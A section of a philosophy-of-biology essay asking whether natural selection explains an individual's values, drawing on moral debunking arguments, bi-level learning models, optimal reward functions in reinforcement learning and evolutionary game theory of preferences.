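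Lewens did not think his case undermined the Negative View, because he took the view to apply only to an individual's genes, which the neighbours do not alter. Brian McLoone, another philosopher of biology, replied that he could find no such restriction in the writings of its defenders, most of whom discuss traits in general. He concluded that the Negative View as traditionally stated was wrong, and that restricting it to genes would be a substantial revision.

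Witteveen agrees with McLoone that the view covers traits of all kinds, but does not think Lewens's case refutes it. He takes the case to describe a developmental explanation that includes selection. The state of the population affects how the girl grows up, and how she grows up explains her taste. Selection still explains only why some traits spread from one generation to the next.

This reply preserves the wording of the Negative View but makes it true by definition. If every effect of selection that reaches an individual through development counts as developmental, no case could show selection making a difference to that individual's traits. McLoone's reading seems closer to the original dispute, which was about whether changing selection could change what a given individual is like, as it can in Lewens's case.

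Pope's equation still holds in this case. The neighbours are part of the girl's environment, so once the environment is fixed, selection has no further influence on her through them. But the case weakens any attempt to use Sober's argument to support the explanatory reading. Selection acting through a child's surroundings can help explain why that child acquires one value rather than another, and learned values are more likely than eye colour to depend on the people nearby.

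### Evolutionary history and moral beliefs

The question of what selection explains also arises in the dispute over moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Opponents of realism often make an evolutionary debunking argument, which uses the evolutionary origin of our moral beliefs to undermine our grounds for holding them. Parents who believed that they ought to care for their children probably left more surviving descendants, and would have done so whether or not the belief was true. Opponents argue that if selection shaped our moral beliefs regardless of their truth, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for those beliefs to match the moral facts.

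The philosopher Andreas Mogensen objected in 2015 that this reasoning confuses ultimate with proximate causes. Even if moral truth had no influence on which tendencies selection spread among our ancestors, living people might still arrive at their moral beliefs by reasoning, or by some kind of moral perception that responds to moral facts. In his 2014 thesis, *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, Mogensen follows Mayr in treating the two kinds of cause as complementary.

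Mogensen objects only to debunking arguments that move directly from the premise that selection does not favor beliefs for being true to the conclusion that our beliefs do not respond to truth. In his thesis, he defends a different debunking argument against moral beliefs, based on the accidents of our ancestry. Whales, for example, have horizontal tail flukes rather than vertical tail fins like those of fish, although this gives them no special advantage in the water. They descend from land mammals that ran by flexing their spines up and down, and selection adapted that motion to swimming. Mogensen thinks that if our moral outlook reflects similar accidents, we have a reason to doubt it.

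Levy and Levy (2016), in *The Debunking Challenge to Realism*, accept that claims about ultimate causes do not entail claims about proximate ones. But they argue that history can still be evidence about present mechanisms, because living organisms inherited those mechanisms from their ancestors. Their example is Swainson's thrush, which breeds in the colder parts of North America and winters in Central and South America. Suppose its migration evolved when the climates of the two regions differed much less than they do now. A rigid inherited programme for flying south would then be unlikely, and it would be more plausible that the birds track climate differences and adjust their route.

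The debunking argument can take the same form. If our ancestors' ways of forming moral beliefs were unlikely to track moral truth, and we inherited those ways, then ours are probably unreliable too. The conclusion is now only probable, and the argument is stronger the more closely our ways of forming beliefs resemble theirs. Levy and Levy point out that inherited traits can respond strongly to the environment. A fruit fly's eye ordinarily has about 1,000 light-receptor cells, but it has about 1,100 if the fly develops at 15°C and 750 at 30°C. People with an evolved moral psychology might likewise revise their judgements towards the truth in the right surroundings.

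A more radical response to Mogensen is to reject his use of the distinction between proximate and ultimate causes. On this view, if the two kinds of cause complement each other, an account of how people form moral beliefs today is incomplete without the history of the capacities they use, and the realist cannot exclude that history by calling it ultimate. The objection is right that the distinction alone does not protect moral realism. But Mogensen also regards the two kinds of cause as complementary, and two explanations can both be needed without either showing that a belief is unreliable. A debunker still has to link the history to the present mechanism, as Levy and Levy do.

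Their reply is compatible with Pope's equation, which assumes full knowledge of the factors it fixes. The researcher in the thrush example uses history because she does not yet know how the birds choose their route.

### Treating the two kinds of explanation as rivals

Evolutionary history can provide evidence about a mechanism but cannot replace a description of it. In 1990 Robert Lickliter and Thomas Berry coined the term "phylogeny fallacy" for treating evolutionary and proximate factors as alternative causes of development. They blamed the fallacy on the idea that genes contain a programme produced by evolution, which development merely carries out.

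Hochman (2013), in *The phylogeny fallacy and the ontogeny fallacy*, thinks this definition depends too much on a disputed theory of development. He redefines the phylogeny fallacy as presenting an evolutionary explanation as if it were a proximate one. Someone commits it by arguing that a trait would have helped our ancestors and then claiming that a genetic programme produces it, without describing how such a programme would work.

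Attributing a trait to evolution or genes can leave out much of how it develops, as research on rats shows. Celia Moore found that a reflex male rats need for mating depends on the activity of certain genes in the spinal cord. Those genes become active because the mother licks the young male's genital area, and she licks males more than females because of a chemical in the males' urine. The reflex reappears so reliably in each generation that it looks programmed, but "it is in the genes" would be a poor account of its development because the mother's behaviour is a necessary step. Similarly, "evolution gave her a sweet tooth" does not describe how the girl came to love honey cake.

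Hochman also describes the reverse mistake, the ontogeny fallacy, in which someone offers a proximate explanation as if it were an evolutionary one. Even a detailed account of how sugar changes the girl's brain does not explain why a mechanism with that response became common among humans. Anyone who inferred from Pope's equation that evolutionary explanations of values are empty would be making this mistake.

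The equation takes a person's reward mechanism as given, so it would hold whether selection had made that mechanism much more common or had no effect on it. We therefore cannot tell from screening off whether selection explains why such mechanisms exist.

A researcher could describe exactly how a forager's brain responds to sugar, and list which local plants are rich in energy, without explaining why the brain rewards eating those plants in particular. If foragers who sought out ripe fruit left more surviving children, that would explain why the brain's response suits the forager's surroundings. It would also help explain a mismatch, such as when a girl wants honey cake so often that her parents have to forbid it during the week, though it is always on the table.

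## Models in which selection sets the reward and an individual learns

A model with one number for each factor reproduces the mismatch between the girl's appetite for honey cake and her surroundings. It also shows what an observer must hold fixed for the screening-off claim to be true.

Let r be a setting of the reward mechanism, e the environment, and w how much effort a person comes to put into getting sweet food. Learning is the inner level of the bi-level problem. It finds the w that minimises a loss f, which measures how far the learner still is from the behaviour that r and e reinforce:

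w*(r, e) = the w that minimises f(w; r, e)

Selection is the outer level. With e₀ for the ancestral environment and F for fitness, it sets the reward:

r* = the r that maximises F(w*(r, e₀))

F appears in the second line but not the first because the learner never responds to fitness itself. Real selection only favours the better of the existing variants, so treating it as finding the best possible r is an idealisation.

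Suppose the loss is f = ½(w − re)². Its slope is w − re, so learning stops when w = re. If fitness was highest at w = 2 and the ancestral environment was e = 1, selection sets r = 2. A descendant who grows up where sugar is three times as plentiful, with e = 3, learns w = 6, three times the effort that was best for her ancestors.

To see how the ancestral target reaches her, write T for the level of effort that was best for the ancestors. Selection gives r = T/e₀, so

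w* = re = (T/e₀)e

T and e₀ affect the result only through their ratio, r. A lineage with T = 2 and e₀ = 1 and a lineage with T = 4 and e₀ = 2 both have r = 2, so descendants of both learn w = 6 when e = 3. An observer who knows r and e therefore learns nothing more about w from finding out which lineage a person belongs to. An observer who knows only e would learn something, because a lineage with T = 2 and e₀ = 2 has r = 1, and its descendants learn only w = 3. If the best level of effort fell to 1 tomorrow, the girl would still learn w = 6, and only later generations could inherit a lower r.

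### When learning has more than one end point

The example works neatly because the loss has a single lowest point. Suppose instead that a child can get energy from honey or nuts, that w₁ and w₂ are her appetites for them, and that her reward mechanism responds only to the total. Let the loss be ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)². Any pair of appetites that adds up to 2 now minimizes the loss.

The pair she ends up with depends on where she starts. Gradient descent is learning by repeated small steps in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Here the slope is w₁ + w₂ − 2 for both appetites, so every step changes them by the same amount. A child who starts at (0, 0) moves to (1, 1) and likes honey and nuts equally. A child who starts at (2, 0) already has a loss of zero, so she stays there and wants only honey. The two children have the same reward, environment and learning rule.

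Selection can act on the starting point too. If many of the nuts in a valley were poisonous, children born with a leaning towards honey would have survived more often, and the start (2, 0) could have spread without any change in the reward mechanism. Selection history would then help predict a child's tastes even with both r and e fixed. This is consistent with Pope's claim, because the learning process includes the brain's starting state, but it contradicts a version of the claim that mentions only reward and environment.

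Mathematicians who study bi-level problems have traditionally handled ties differently. In the optimistic formulation, the inner level takes whichever of its equally good solutions is best for the outer level, and in the pessimistic formulation it takes the worst. Suppose fitness depends only on w₁, the appetite for honey. The optimistic solution is (2, 0) if fitness is highest at w₁ = 2 and (0, 2) if fitness is highest at w₁ = 0, even though the reward, environment and loss are the same in both cases. The target now affects what the individual wants without passing through r, so the screening-off equation is false.

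That would threaten the claim about people only if the brain chose between equally rewarding habits by their effect on reproductive success, and there is little reason to expect that. Even in machine learning, Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) report in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* that most widely used algorithms target neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic solution.

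### Cold and warm starts

Vicol and colleagues studied what these algorithms do instead. In a cold start, the inner level restarts learning from the same initial values each time the outer level changes its setting. In a warm start, it continues from its current values. If the inner loss has one lowest point and learning always runs to the end, the two procedures give the same result. If there are many lowest points and the loss is quadratic, as in the honey and nuts example, learning ends at the solution closest to where it started, so the result of a warm start can depend on earlier settings.

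The size of this effect surprised the researchers. Their task was dataset distillation, in which the outer level designs a tiny artificial training set, the inner level trains a classifier on that set alone, and the outer level scores the classifier on the original data. Only the outer level uses the original data, so one might expect the artificial set to contain everything the classifier learns about that data.

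In one test, the original data were images of handwritten digits and the artificial set was a single image with an adjustable label. Vicol and colleagues measured how many of the original digits each classifier recognised:

- 30.7% with cold starts
- 90.8% with warm starts
- 12.9% when a new classifier trained from scratch on the image and label from the warm-start run

During the warm-start run, the label's weight kept shifting among the ten digits, so the classifier trained on all of them and retained much of what it had learned. The final image and label therefore do not screen off the original data from the classifier, but the full sequence of images and labels does, given the classifier's initial state.

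Human generations are closer to cold starts, because each child's brain develops anew and what earlier generations learned can reach the child only through the environment, which includes other people and the things they leave behind. Within one life, however, learning starts warm, building on what was learned before. A woman's tastes may still reflect what she found rewarding at six, so her present reward mechanism can be as poor a guide to her tastes as the final image was to the classifier.

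Individuals also have limited time to learn. *Test like you Train in Implicit Deep Learning* (2023) points out that Vicol and colleagues did not consider learners that start afresh but stop after a fixed number of steps. For such learners, the starting state matters even when the loss has only one lowest point. With r = 2 and e = 3, a learner that halves its distance from 6 at each step reaches 4.5 after two steps if it starts at 0, and 5.5 if it starts at 4.

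### The reward that produces the most fitness

In the sweet-food example, selection gives the learner a reward that leads straight to the ancestral optimum. But finding food or a mate usually takes a long series of actions, and an animal has to learn for itself which ones work. Researchers model this as reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked which reward would give such an agent the highest fitness.

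They called it the optimal reward function. Take an agent A, a set of reward functions that A could have, and a distribution P of environments in which it might live. A reward function r and an environment E drawn from P together produce a life history h, the record of everything that happens while the agent learns. The optimal reward function is then

r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h), where E varies according to P and h comes from A learning in E with r

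One candidate for r is fitness, for example one point for each child and nothing for anything else. The best reward function therefore can't do worse than a reward based on fitness, and the simulations tested whether it could do better.

In the first of them, the agent moves around a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. The corners vary between environments but stay the same throughout a life of 75,000 steps. Fitness goes up by one for each step the agent is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent cannot eat.

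Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a value to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one assigned −0.01 to being hungry but not thirsty and −0.05 to being hungry and thirsty, so it penalised thirst even though thirst was not part of the fitness measure. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered too, because agents that found relief from thirst too rewarding did not eat often enough.

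The second simulation put the food in boxes. A closed box contained food, which escaped unless the agent opened the box and ate at the next step. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions made hunger less unpleasant while a box was half open. Agents with this reward spent the foodless half of their lives running between the boxes and opening them, and they were ready to eat when food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward mostly waited near one box. Nothing an agent did in the first half could raise its fitness at the time, so the reward function, rather than direct pursuit of fitness, explains the box-opening.

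Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, added a case in which a reward for fitness did worse than no reward at all. A simulated bird searches three corridors for a worm that it cannot see until it is on the same square. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. Over lives of 10,000 steps, in 200 environments, the average numbers of worms eaten were:

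- about 1 with a reward for eating alone
- about 61 with no reward, so that the bird moved at random
- about 409 with the best reward function

The best reward function gave a weight of 0.989 to doing things the bird had not done recently and 0.147 to eating. The bird plans with a model of its world that leaves out where it has already looked, so it keeps expecting food where it once found some. If it is rewarded only for eating, it gets stuck. A large reward for novelty compensates for the flaw in its model.

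Singh and colleagues conclude that one major function of such rewards is to compensate for an agent's limitations. An agent with enough time, a stable environment and an adequate way of representing it could learn to maximise fitness from a simple fitness-based reward. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis apply the same idea to design and argue that an agent may serve its designer's goals better if its own goals differ from them.

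In the sweet-food example, the learner missed the ancestral optimum only because the environment had changed. In the simulations, however, the reward departs from fitness even in the environments for which the search selected it. So even if the environment has not changed, inferring what descendants find rewarding requires knowing both what was good for their ancestors and what those ancestors were bad at learning.

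The reward mechanism and the learning process also fit each other. The bird's love of novelty is useful because the bird plans poorly, and a bird that remembered where it had looked might develop quite different habits from the same reward. Anyone who fixes R must therefore also fix L.

The simulations are not evidence that the screening-off claim is true of people, because the programmers built them so that selection could affect behaviour only through the reward. They computed fitness from each life history, searched through possible reward functions and kept the ones that scored best, without simulating births and deaths.

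### Populations that evolve and learn

Some older simulations modeled whole populations of learners that lived and died. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether individuals could learn if natural selection were the only feedback. Their agents inherited two neural networks, an evaluation network and an action network. According to *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020), the evaluation network rated the agent's situation and stayed the same throughout its life. The action network selected the agent's actions, and learning adjusted this network, guided by the evaluation network.

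Ackley and Littman found that populations with both evolution and learning survived to the end of the simulation more successfully than populations with only one of them. Selection acted on both the evaluation network, which corresponds to r in the bi-level problem, and the inherited version of the action network, which corresponds to the starting state. Even with an agent's evaluation network and surroundings fixed, its ancestry could still help predict its behaviour, because the agent also inherited its initial action network.

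In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) argued that learning makes an animal better adapted only if the animal has an innate way to judge how its actions affect its fitness. For example, injuries hurt, so the animal learns to avoid them. Batali and Grundy also argued that this way of judging must evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates, and they simulated populations in which it did.

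Learning can also change which genes selection favours. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) models an animal whose brain has 20 possible connections, only one arrangement of which is useful. Each connection has its own gene, which can be 1 (connection present), 0 (connection absent) or ? (set by learning).

Without learning, evolution would have to find one arrangement out of 2²⁰, or about a million, and an animal with 19 correct connections would be no fitter than one with none. An animal with ten correct fixed genes and ten question marks has only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, arrangements to try, and may find the right one during its life. Learning therefore makes animals fitter when some of their connections are correctly fixed and the rest can be learned, so selection can approach the good arrangement gradually. Hinton and Nowlan compared this to looking for a needle in a haystack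 when someone tells you that you are getting close.

In the simulation, the question marks became more common at first. But learning took time, and animals that found the arrangement sooner had higher fitness, so correct fixed genes then replaced many of the question marks. The learned arrangement became partly innate, although no animal passed on what it had learned.

This adds an arrow to the causal graph, from what the ancestors learned to the selection among them. The new arrow does not affect Pope's equation, because it points into S and leaves the direct causes of a living individual's values unchanged. But an animal born with all 20 connections and an animal that learned ten of them end up with the same brain, so one cannot tell from the finished brain how much of it selection had fixed in advance.

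Abrantes and colleagues instead tried to do without the outer level of selection. They gave simulated agents a reward defined to match the survival and reproduction of the agents' genes, and let learning alone search for better behaviour. They note that this is possible only in a simulation, where someone outside the agent can supply the reward. Even then, fitness affects what an agent learns only through its reward, so values that match fitness are as compatible with screening off as values that depart from it. Abrantes and colleagues also point out that when many agents learn at once, each changes the others' surroundings, so the best reward may change.

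### Inheritance between the levels, and rewards designed by machine

The Price equation, a standard tool of evolutionary biology, gives a way to write down what passes between the two levels. For the reward setting r, it reads:

change in average r = Cov(relative fitness, r) + E(relative fitness × change in r from parent to offspring)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if individuals with a higher r tend to be fitter, and E is the average over the parents. The first term comes from some variants leaving more offspring than others, and the second from offspring differing from their parents.

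Suppose that half of a population has r = 1 and half has r = 2, and that e = 1, so the two groups learn w = 1 and w = 2. If they leave an average of 2 and 3 offspring per parent, their relative fitnesses are 0.8 and 1.2. In the next generation, 40% have r = 1 and 60% have r = 2. The average r has risen from 1.5 to 1.6, and the first term accounts for the whole rise. Learning contributed to it because w determined how many offspring each group had, but w was not inherited. A parent with r = 1 who learned w = 2 might leave more offspring, but those offspring would still have r = 1.

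Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses the Price equation to put natural selection and most learning algorithms into one form. Each update consists of a push towards better performance, scaled by a measure of distance, plus a bias and some noise. He distinguishes learning within lower-level units whose results are heritable (a warm start) from learning whose results are not (a cold start). Frank stresses that his law is a way of dividing up change and not an empirical hypothesis. The shared form alone is therefore no reason to expect selection and learning to arrive at similar results.

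Engineers now also build the two-level arrangement for practical purposes. In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), the outer level is a small language model that writes a reward formula from simple checks, such as whether the task succeeded and how good the steps were in each third of the attempt. A second model trains on that reward, and its success on a separate set of tasks becomes the first model's reward. The outer model learns which formulas work, whereas the searches by Singh and colleagues only ranked them.

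One set of tests used text-based household tasks, including two kinds that were absent from training. As in the grid worlds, the best reward differed from the measure of success. On the two new kinds of task, a model rewarded only for success completed 29.7% of the tasks, and a model rewarded with a plain average of all the checks completed 30.5%. A model rewarded with the formula that the outer model found completed 65.0%.

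Cheng and colleagues also compared two ways of starting the inner model. In the first, each trial began from the same base model. In the second, each round started from the best model of the previous round and had its own formula. The second method did better on the unfamiliar household tasks, with 76.4%. On familiar tasks in a simulated science laboratory, it reached 98.2%, compared with 47.7% for the first method.

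The separate set of tasks had helped to choose the starting models, so some of this advantage might have come from information passed on through a warm start, as with the handwritten digits. But Cheng and colleagues obtained these figures by training a fresh model on the chosen formulas in their original order. The new model inherited only the sequence of rewards from the earlier ones. An observer who had recorded only the last formula would not have known what the new model had trained on.

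## Evolving preferences in economics and game theory

Economists have built models with the same two levels, in which selection sets what people want and people then act on it. They usually describe wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, and assume that a person chooses the option with the highest expected number. Economists have also tried to explain why people care about much more than how many surviving offspring they have, which is the obvious thing for the function to count if selection favours whoever leaves the most descendants.

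In Pope's terms, an inherited utility function corresponds to the reward mechanism (R).

### Why people want food and not only offspring

A person who judged every choice by the number of children it produced would have very little evidence. Robson and Robalino (2025) give an example in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* in which option A yields two children with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B reverses these probabilities. A woman with no inborn preference tries each option once, commits to whichever gave her more children, and tosses a coin if they tie. She settles on A two-thirds of the time, so her final choice yields 1.56 children on average. A woman born with a preference for A always chooses it and averages 1.67. Her preference reflects the results of a very large number of trials by her ancestors.

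Selection still leaves many decisions to the individual, because she can see which trees have ripe fruit this week and no inherited rule could have anticipated that. Economists compare this to a contract in which a firm's owner rewards results and its manager makes the daily decisions. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, adds that a utility function is compact. To choose correctly between any two of 100 foods, a forager would need either 4,950 separate rules or 100 numbers and a way to compare them. His *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, also published in 2001, shows that a simple rule based on such a function does as well as possible in unfamiliar gambles, and that any rule that does as well in all such gambles must behave as if it contained that function.

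In Robson's models, the utility of food matches its contribution to producing offspring. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show that the two come apart when people misjudge their situation. In their model, a forager can accept or reject an option, such as a risky meal. Accepting changes her chance of surviving to reproduce by Δ, and her own estimate of that change is δ. Survival is worth 1 to her and the act of eating is worth y, so she eats if y + δ > 0. The y that gives her the highest fitness satisfies

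E(Δ | δ = −y) = 0

This means that in cases where she is undecided, eating should make no difference to her survival on average. If she already judges those cases correctly, the best y is zero, and she would eat only because she understood that food kept her alive.

Suppose that her chance of survival if she eats is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that she sees it exactly. If she does not eat, her chance is always 1/3, but she estimates it from a useless signal that is also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. When she estimates the benefit of eating as δ, the true benefit is on average 1/6 + δ/2. Without any pleasure in eating, she is undecided at δ = 0, where eating would raise her chance of survival by an average of 1/6. A pleasure of y = 1/3 corrects this, because she is then undecided at δ = −1/3, where the average benefit is zero.

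The pleasure therefore corrects a forager's mistakes when choices are close and does not measure the food's value. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that people need no separate taste for courtship if they like sex and know that courtship leads to it. So the strength of a taste is a poor guide to how much its object mattered to our ancestors' reproduction.

The best utility function can also depend on which options are in sight. A forager may have good information about the dangers of today's hunt but poor information about next year's famine, so she does well to trust her judgement when deciding whether to hunt and to trust it less when deciding whether to eat a steak in front of her. Selection can produce this behaviour by making an uneaten steak unpleasant to look at. Samuelson and Swinkels use the model to explain why people put cashews away before dinner. To predict such choices, an observer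 must know whether the household has nuts and whether they are on the table or in the pantry.

### Happiness that depends on comparison

Robson thought it very plausible that concern with status had a biological origin, but in 2001 he found no definitive account of it. Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, offer one explanation of why people compare themselves with others. They treat happiness as an instrument for ranking choices and assume it has two limits. A brain can produce only so much happiness or misery, and a person cannot tell two options apart if she expects nearly the same happiness from both.

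If happiness rose evenly from the worst possible harvest to the best, most everyday options would feel much the same. The best happiness function under these assumptions is a single step. As the smallest noticeable difference shrinks towards zero, the step settles at the harvest a person could expect from doing her best, so she is happy if she reaches it and unhappy if she does not. Rayo and Becker compare this adjustment to the pupil of an eye opening in the dark.

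The position of the step has to change with her prospects. Her own past harvests help predict what she can achieve if her luck tends to persist, and her neighbours' harvests help if they share the same weather. In one version of the model, the step is at

her harvest last year + neighbours' average this year − neighbours' average last year

Suppose that she gathered 10 baskets of fruit last year and her neighbours averaged 8. This year they average 11, so she needs 10 + 11 − 8 = 13 to be happy, and gathering 10 again will disappoint her. By next year she will be used to her neighbours' success. If everyone gathers the same amounts again, she will need only 10 + 11 − 11 = 10, so her 10 baskets will be enough.

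In this model, her fitness depends only on her own harvest. A researcher who inferred from her envy that high rank had itself helped her ancestors reproduce would be wrong. Rayo and Becker note that envy would also evolve if rank did affect fitness, so two different selection histories could produce it. An observer who knew her happiness function and everyone's harvests could predict how she felt without knowing which history had occurred.

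### A game between two foragers

In these models, other people affect what a person can expect but do not react to what she wants. In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a method, later named the indirect evolutionary approach, for cases in which they do react. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) summarises it as a loop in which preferences shape behaviour, behaviour determines fitness, and fitness governs how preferences evolve. Within a lifetime, preferences are fixed and people satisfy them as well as they can.

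Suppose that two foragers collect honey from the same cliff and choose efforts x₁ and x₂. The more they collect between them, the less each unit of effort brings in. The first forager's fitness is

x₁(1 − x₁ − x₂)

and the second's is the same with the numbers swapped. However, each acts as if the 1 were some inherited number α, so the first tries to maximise x₁(α₁ − x₁ − x₂). A forager with α above 1 is keener on honey than is good for her fitness, given what the other does. The slope of her utility is α₁ − 2x₁ − x₂, which is zero when

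x₁ = (α₁ − x₂)/2

**Hidden preferences.** Suppose first that nobody can see anyone else's α. A forager correctly expects an average effort of m from others and chooses (α₁ − m)/2. Her fitness would be highest at (1 − m)/2. These efforts are equal only if α₁ = 1, and any other value lowers her fitness by (α₁ − 1)²/4. Selection therefore favours α = 1 whatever the rest of the population does. Once everyone has α = 1, each forager's effort x satisfies x = (1 − x)/2, so x = 1/3 and her fitness is 1/3 × 1/3 ≈ 0.111.

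**Visible preferences.** Now suppose that the foragers can see each other's α and that each correctly anticipates the other's effort. Solving the two equations for effort together gives

x₁ = (2α₁ − α₂)/3 and x₂ = (2α₂ − α₁)/3

A higher α₁ now also makes the other forager hold back. Substituting these efforts into the first forager's fitness gives (2α₁ − α₂)(3 − α₁ − α₂)/9, which is highest at α₁ = (6 − α₂)/4. If both foragers have the same α, this condition holds only at α = 1.2. Each then chooses an effort of 0.4 and has a fitness of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, which is lower than when preferences were hidden.

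The following figures for visible preferences show why the keener type spreads anyway.

| Own α | Other's α | Own effort | Own fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.467 | 0.124 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.267 | 0.071 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.080 |

A forager with α = 1.2 has higher fitness than one with α = 1, whichever type the other forager is. But when both have α = 1.2, neither gains from the other holding back, and both collect too much.

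### What an observer has to fix in the game

Once the other forager's effort is fixed, the first forager's choice is (α₁ − x₂)/2, which contains no fitness term. If the cliff became poorer and fitness changed to x₁(0.9 − x₁ − x₂), two foragers with α = 1.2 would still choose 0.4 each, but their fitness would fall from 0.08 to 0.04. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) makes the general point that in the indirect evolutionary approach, players' behaviour is independent of the fitness function, which only determines how much fitness their actions bring.

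Fixing a forager's own preference and the rules of the game does not screen off evolution's influence on her choice, because that choice also depends on her neighbour's preference. A woman with α = 1.2 chooses 0.4 if her neighbour also has α = 1.2, but about 0.467 if her neighbour has α = 1. Suppose an observer knows her α and the rules but nothing about her neighbour, whose family has lived in the same valley for generations. Learning that people there have long been able to read one another's preferences would make α = 1.2 more likely for the neighbour, and so change the prediction for the woman. Selection would then be affecting her choice through her neighbour's preference. Pope's sentence allows for this because other people are part of the environment, but the description of the environment has to include them as well as the cliff and its honey.

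The same is true when preferences are hidden. A woman with α = 1.2 chooses 0.433 if she expects others to choose 1/3, and 0.4 if she expects them to choose 0.4. Selection on her neighbours' families has affected what she can expect, so the observer must also know her expectation.

The two efforts also depend on each other, which would create a loop in a causal graph of the kind described earlier. Solving for both efforts removes the loop. In the visible case, the first forager's effort is (2α₁ − α₂)/3, so an observer can fix the two inherited preferences and leave out the neighbour's effort.

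### How much depends on what others can see

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) studied the general case, in which players are matched at random and can have any preferences over the outcomes of a two-player game. When players cannot see each other's preferences, every stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium in fitness, meaning that neither player could gain fitness by changing only her own action. In the honey game, that equilibrium is 1/3 each.

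When preferences are fully visible, they found that a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other action would give both players higher fitness if both took it. In the honey game, the efficient effort is 1/4 each, with a fitness of 0.125. The result of 0.4 each differs because it allows only α to vary. Suppose a new type chooses 0.4 against the usual foragers and 1/4 against its own kind. It does as well as everyone else in most encounters and better when it meets its own kind, so it can spread. The preferences that selection favours therefore depend on which variants can arise as well as on the fitness function.

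Even a small chance of seeing other people's preferences can change which preferences evolve. In a population where everyone has α = 1, a forager with α = 1 + d loses d²/4 in each hidden encounter and gains (d − 2d²)/9 in each visible one. If d is small enough, the gain outweighs the loss even when only one encounter in a hundred is visible, so selection pushes α slightly above 1. Dekel and his co-authors showed more generally that an inefficient equilibrium that is stable when preferences are hidden may become unstable if there is even the slightest chance of seeing them. Their result concerns signals that are rare but fully reveal the other player's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, shows that if the signals are almost uninformative, every equilibrium in which each player would lose by changing her action remains stable, however often the signals occur.

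Visible preferences also give an advantage to impostors. Suppose a forager with α = 1 passes for one with α = 1.2 in a population where everyone else has α = 1.2. Her neighbour chooses 0.4, she replies with 0.3, and her fitness is 0.09 while the others have 0.08. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) describes this weakness in models that assume preferences are visible, and lets the abilities to detect and fake preferences evolve along with the preferences. Human faces and reputations reveal something about what people want, but people can also lie, so neither the hidden nor the visible version of the honey game describes them exactly.

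### When like meets like

When preferences are hidden, selection leads back to α = 1 only if people meet at random. Relatives and neighbours often share inherited traits and deal with each other more than with strangers. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, kept preferences hidden but allowed people to meet their own type more often than by chance. They found that selection then favours a mixture of self-interest and a form of morality in which a person does what would be best if everyone did the same.

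In the honey game, write κ for the weight on morality and y for the other forager's effort. A forager who chooses x then maximises

(1 − κ) × x(1 − x − y) + κ × x(1 − 2x)

The first part is her actual fitness, and the second is what her fitness would be if the other forager also chose x. The slope of the whole expression in x is zero when 1 − 2(1 + κ)x − (1 − κ)y = 0. If both foragers have the same κ, each chooses x = 1/(3 + κ), which is 1/3 for a purely selfish pair (κ = 0) and the efficient 1/4 for a purely moral pair (κ = 1).

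Alger and Weibull show that the stable κ equals the index of assortativity, a measure of how much more often people meet their own type than they would by chance. If a rare type chooses x while everyone else chooses y, and its members meet each other with probability σ, their average fitness is (1 − σ) × x(1 − x − y) + σ × x(1 − 2x). This is the same expression with σ in place of κ. A forager with κ = σ therefore chooses the effort that would give a rare type the highest fitness, so no newcomer can do better. If foragers interacted only with their full siblings and inherited their type unchanged from either parent with equal chance, σ would be 1/2. Each would then choose an effort of about 0.286 and have a fitness of about 0.122.

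If such a forager moved to a town full of strangers, she would keep the same κ, although selection would now favour a lower one. Anyone who knew her κ and how the strangers behaved could predict her choice without knowing whom her ancestors dealt with.

Alger and Weibull take the pattern of meetings as given, but people also choose whom to deal with, partly based on what they want. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* combines the two and finds that neither selfish nor efficient preferences always win. Selfishness protects people from exploitation, but it can leave them in arrangements that are bad for everyone.

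### Preferences that nobody learns

The foragers in these games inherit α or κ and keep it for life, whereas Pope's claim is about lasting preferences that people acquire. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (2012) distinguishes innate sources of utility from conditioned ones. The girl's pleasure in sugar is innate, but her feeling that a feast is incomplete without honey cake is conditioned, and the games have no variable for conditioned preferences. They show that choices can be independent of selection once preferences and other people's behaviour are fixed, but not that the process that forms a person's preferences can be.

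Some models let preferences change within a lifetime, but only in limited ways. Rayo and Becker's gatherer gets used to larger harvests, yet a harvest remains the only thing that can make her happy. Robson, Whitehead and Robalino (2022) model utility that adjusts in real time to the range of rewards a person encounters, so that she makes fewer mistakes telling those rewards apart. This changes how strongly she responds to a reward but does not give her a new kind of thing to care about.

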